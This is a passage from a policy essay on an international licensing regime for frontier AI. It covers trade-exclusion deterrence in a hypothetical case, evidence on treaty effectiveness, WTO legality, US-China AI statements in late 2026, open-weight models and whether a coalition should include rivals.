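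This assumes that a state that breaks the rules will certainly lose its market. If Estmark sees only an even chance of that, because nobody may notice or members may not act, the result changes a great deal:

| What is at stake for Estmark | Share needed if exclusion is certain | Share needed if the chance is even |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost of 15 | More than 15% | More than 30% |
| The same cost and a strategic gain of 60 | More than 75% | 150%, which is impossible |
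| Both, but exclusion also cuts off chips worth 40 | More than 35% | 110%, which is impossible |

The example leaves out how exclusion would hurt the members. Velden's hospitals and companies would lose Larkfield's model, and if they depend on it, Estmark may not believe the threat. American allies are in this position, since most of the frontier models they use are American. The example also leaves out other customers. If Estmark could sell half of its lost exports elsewhere, the shares needed in the first two rows would double even if exclusion were certain.

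The figure of 60 is the least reliable, because no government can calculate what a military lead is worth. The IAIO's exclusion of military AI would reduce this figure. If Estmark's army could keep building its own models, and this preserved 40 of the 60, the share needed would fall from 75% to 35%. The regime would then be easier to join, but it would not cover some of the most dangerous models.

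### What past treaties achieved

Earlier treaties provide some evidence on whether penalties matter. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research on treaties' effects. The lead author describes the ten-year project in an article for Democracy Without Borders. His team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

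Hoffman and colleagues found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In other fields, including security, the environment and shipping, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that might make treaties more effective.

Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. That goes somewhat further than the finding, because the successful treaties were about trade or finance, whereas the IAIO would use trade to enforce a safety agreement. A government that signs a trade deal usually wants access to the other side's market and can soon see whether tariffs have fallen. The study's support for the IAIO comes from its more tentative result about enforcement. Shipping, one of the IAIO's three models, is also among the fields where treaties mostly fell short.

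The study's 224 evaluations cover a tiny part of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers may have picked unusual ones to evaluate. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and if they mostly sign those they already meant to obey, a treaty can look effective without changing anything. Part of the gap between the fields may be due to measurement, because official statistics record trade flows but nobody can count the wars that a security treaty prevented.

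There is also evidence that penalties aren't the whole explanation. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a later commentary, reports that Hoffman's team suggests effective treaties work more by changing what governments regard as normal than through long legal processes. It can be hard to tell how well a regime works. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the money-laundering regime's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

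### When trade law would allow a ban

If Velden barred Larkfield's model because Estmark had lost its certification, Estmark could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In an appendix to the IAIO paper, Trager and colleagues conclude that such a ban looks lawful at first sight. They also note a debate over whether trade law covers AI, since states have made no specific commitments on it.

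The WTO's agreements on goods and services let a state restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health. The restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily or be protectionism in disguise. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO judges weigh how important the interest is, how much the measure helps protect it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available.

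Preventing a catastrophe is clearly important, so the outcome would depend on the details of the ban. Velden could argue that it can't rely on approvals from a regulator that has failed an audit. Estmark would reply that Velden could test Larkfield's model itself, which would restrict trade less than a ban. Velden would find it much harder to defend a ban on washing machines with motors that an uncertified model helped design, because those machines are no more dangerous than any others. Trager and colleagues say the exceptions usually apply to a final product, and only arguably to how a company made it.

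The closest precedent is a US ban in the 1990s on shrimp from countries that didn't make their fishermen protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but found it discriminatory, partly because the United States had insisted on essentially its own rules and had negotiated seriously with only some of the countries. The United States then began to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. An IAIO would therefore be less vulnerable to a legal challenge if it judged results, let any state apply and gave a failing state time to improve. Trade rules on technical standards also favour measures based on international standards, which the IAIO would supply, so these would be harder to challenge than a standard written by a few of Estmark's competitors.

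Velden could instead rely on the security exception, which covers any action a state "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". That wording gives governments a lot of room, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that judges may check whether the conditions for using the exception exist. Even a clear ruling might not settle the matter, because a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when it lost its quorum after the United States blocked new appointments.

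### What governments said in late 2026

President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) also quotes him saying that the technology has bad elements that need careful management. His administration took Fable offline in June, so he seems to object mainly to other countries having a say. The United States hosts the G20 summit in Miami in December, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes a programme centred on deregulation, energy and innovation.

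His government is nonetheless talking to China. In September the two countries agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

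Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's official account is compatible with Bessent's but vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control. Without a written agreement, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

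Shared testing methods would help a future certifier, but nothing announced so far would let either country inspect or refuse the other's training runs. American chip policy also makes it harder to bring China into a licensing regime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Department of Commerce further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A promise of chips can persuade a state to comply only if complying would get it the chips. Bessent presents the American lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, which suggests that China couldn't earn the best chips by regulating well.

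China says it wants more international cooperation, but mostly in spreading the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their AI abilities. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. A year earlier his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. With these offers, China competes directly with a Western coalition for the support of countries like Velden, which can get a Chinese model without accepting anyone's licensing rules.

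The European Union can influence foreign developers without a new international body, because they must follow the AI Act to sell there. Apple, Google and Microsoft adopted EU privacy policy to keep their European customers, and Trager and colleagues report that the EU's privacy law influenced company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries. But the AI Act doesn't require approval before release, so countries that copied it would adopt disclosure rules and powers to withdraw models rather than licensing.

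The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva. Both are forums for evidence and discussion. An opinion article in UN Today argues that a binding global regime is not imminent, because the UN needs consensus among states with competing interests while the technology advances in months. Its author thinks the major powers could more realistically agree on thresholds, evaluation methods and incident reports.

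According to TechCentral, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an international forum outside the UN, led by the United States, in a July 2026 Financial Times article. His 2023 proposal with two colleagues went further, and Trager and colleagues list it among the plans for central inspection modelled on the IAEA. American leadership might make Washington more willing to take part, but it gives China little reason to join. If the forum had no penalties, it would also lack what Tom Wheeler thinks made the international banking standards work.

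### Open-weight models and the value of a refusal

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag held, anyone could have downloaded a similarly capable model by about December, even if Estmark had refused Larkfield's model in August instead of approving it. The open-weight model might also have been more dangerous than Larkfield's, since users could remove its safeguards.

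Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some of their developers release them openly on principle. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, and he released his company's latest model openly.

The four-month lag is an average for general ability, so the lag for any particular danger could be shorter or longer. An open-weight developer might match a closed model at writing software within weeks but take a year to match it at biology. The refusal might also lengthen the lag. Developers can train a model to imitate a rival's answers only if they can query the rival's model. If Estmark kept Larkfield's model off the market, foreign developers would have to reach the same ability without imitating it.

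Even a short delay can help if people use it. Software companies could spend four months repairing the flaws that Larkfield's model had found, as American companies did with Mythos. A delay that short helps much less against biological weapons, because a country can't build up its vaccine production or hospital capacity in four months.

Open weights also weaken the trade penalty. A developer that gives its model away has few exports to lose, so in the earlier example the 100 might be closer to 10, and no coalition could deter it by refusing to buy. Withholding chips would be the main penalty left. Bessent says that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it is building its own supply, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat to withhold chips will work for some years and then lose its force.

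### Allies only, or rivals too

The best argument for a coalition of allies is that it can start without China's consent. Trager and colleagues expect a small group of aligned states to set up a regime faster, share secrets more willingly, and be more likely to trust each other's judgement when one of them withholds something. The allies also control most of the supply of advanced chips. A coalition needn't be permanent. Belfield imagines the United States and its allies training frontier models in a joint project with private companies, and making agreements with adversaries only at the last stage.

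Ryan makes the opposite case in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a reply to Amodei's essay. A biological weapon designed with an AI model would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances. Inspectors therefore need access to wherever the danger is, which may be in places their governments do not trust. He adds that countries with weak health systems and poor cyber defences are among the most exposed, and will be reluctant to follow rules written by others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections included rivals from the start. He wants the UN to begin work on verifying limits on frontier AI. He also wants an institution broader than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

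Ryan admits that inspection may fail. States spent a decade negotiating a way to verify the ban on biological weapons, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early. The same history could also support the allies' case, since ten years of talks that included everyone produced no agreement.

The coalition example gives another reason to include rivals. Estmark's strategic gain of 60 came from being able to do what its rival couldn't, or from keeping up with a rival that had no limits. If the rival accepts the same limits and Estmark can check that it keeps them, the gain might fall to 10, and the share of exports needed to deter Estmark would drop from 75% to 25%. A coalition of allies can't reduce the gain this way, because the rival that worries its members is outside it. But without reliable checks on training,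 Estmark would still assume that the rival was exceeding the limits, and including the rival would change very little.

The United States and China do share some interests. Trager and colleagues point out that the great powers all want to prevent a global catastrophe and to stop smaller groups from gaining the means to threaten them, for instance through open-weight models. China's support for open release suggests that it doesn't yet see such models as a threat of this kind, or that it cares more about the influence it gains from releasing them.

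The two approaches can also coexist, with loose standards for every country and stricter ones among allies. How much the allies could enforce by themselves would depend on how far their developers are ahead. If the lead is four months, a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of it, which the developers might accept. They would probably not accept being refused a license for a year while developers elsewhere overtook them. A refusal that long would need China's agreement, and the written agreements on AI between China and the United States so far cover only an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents.
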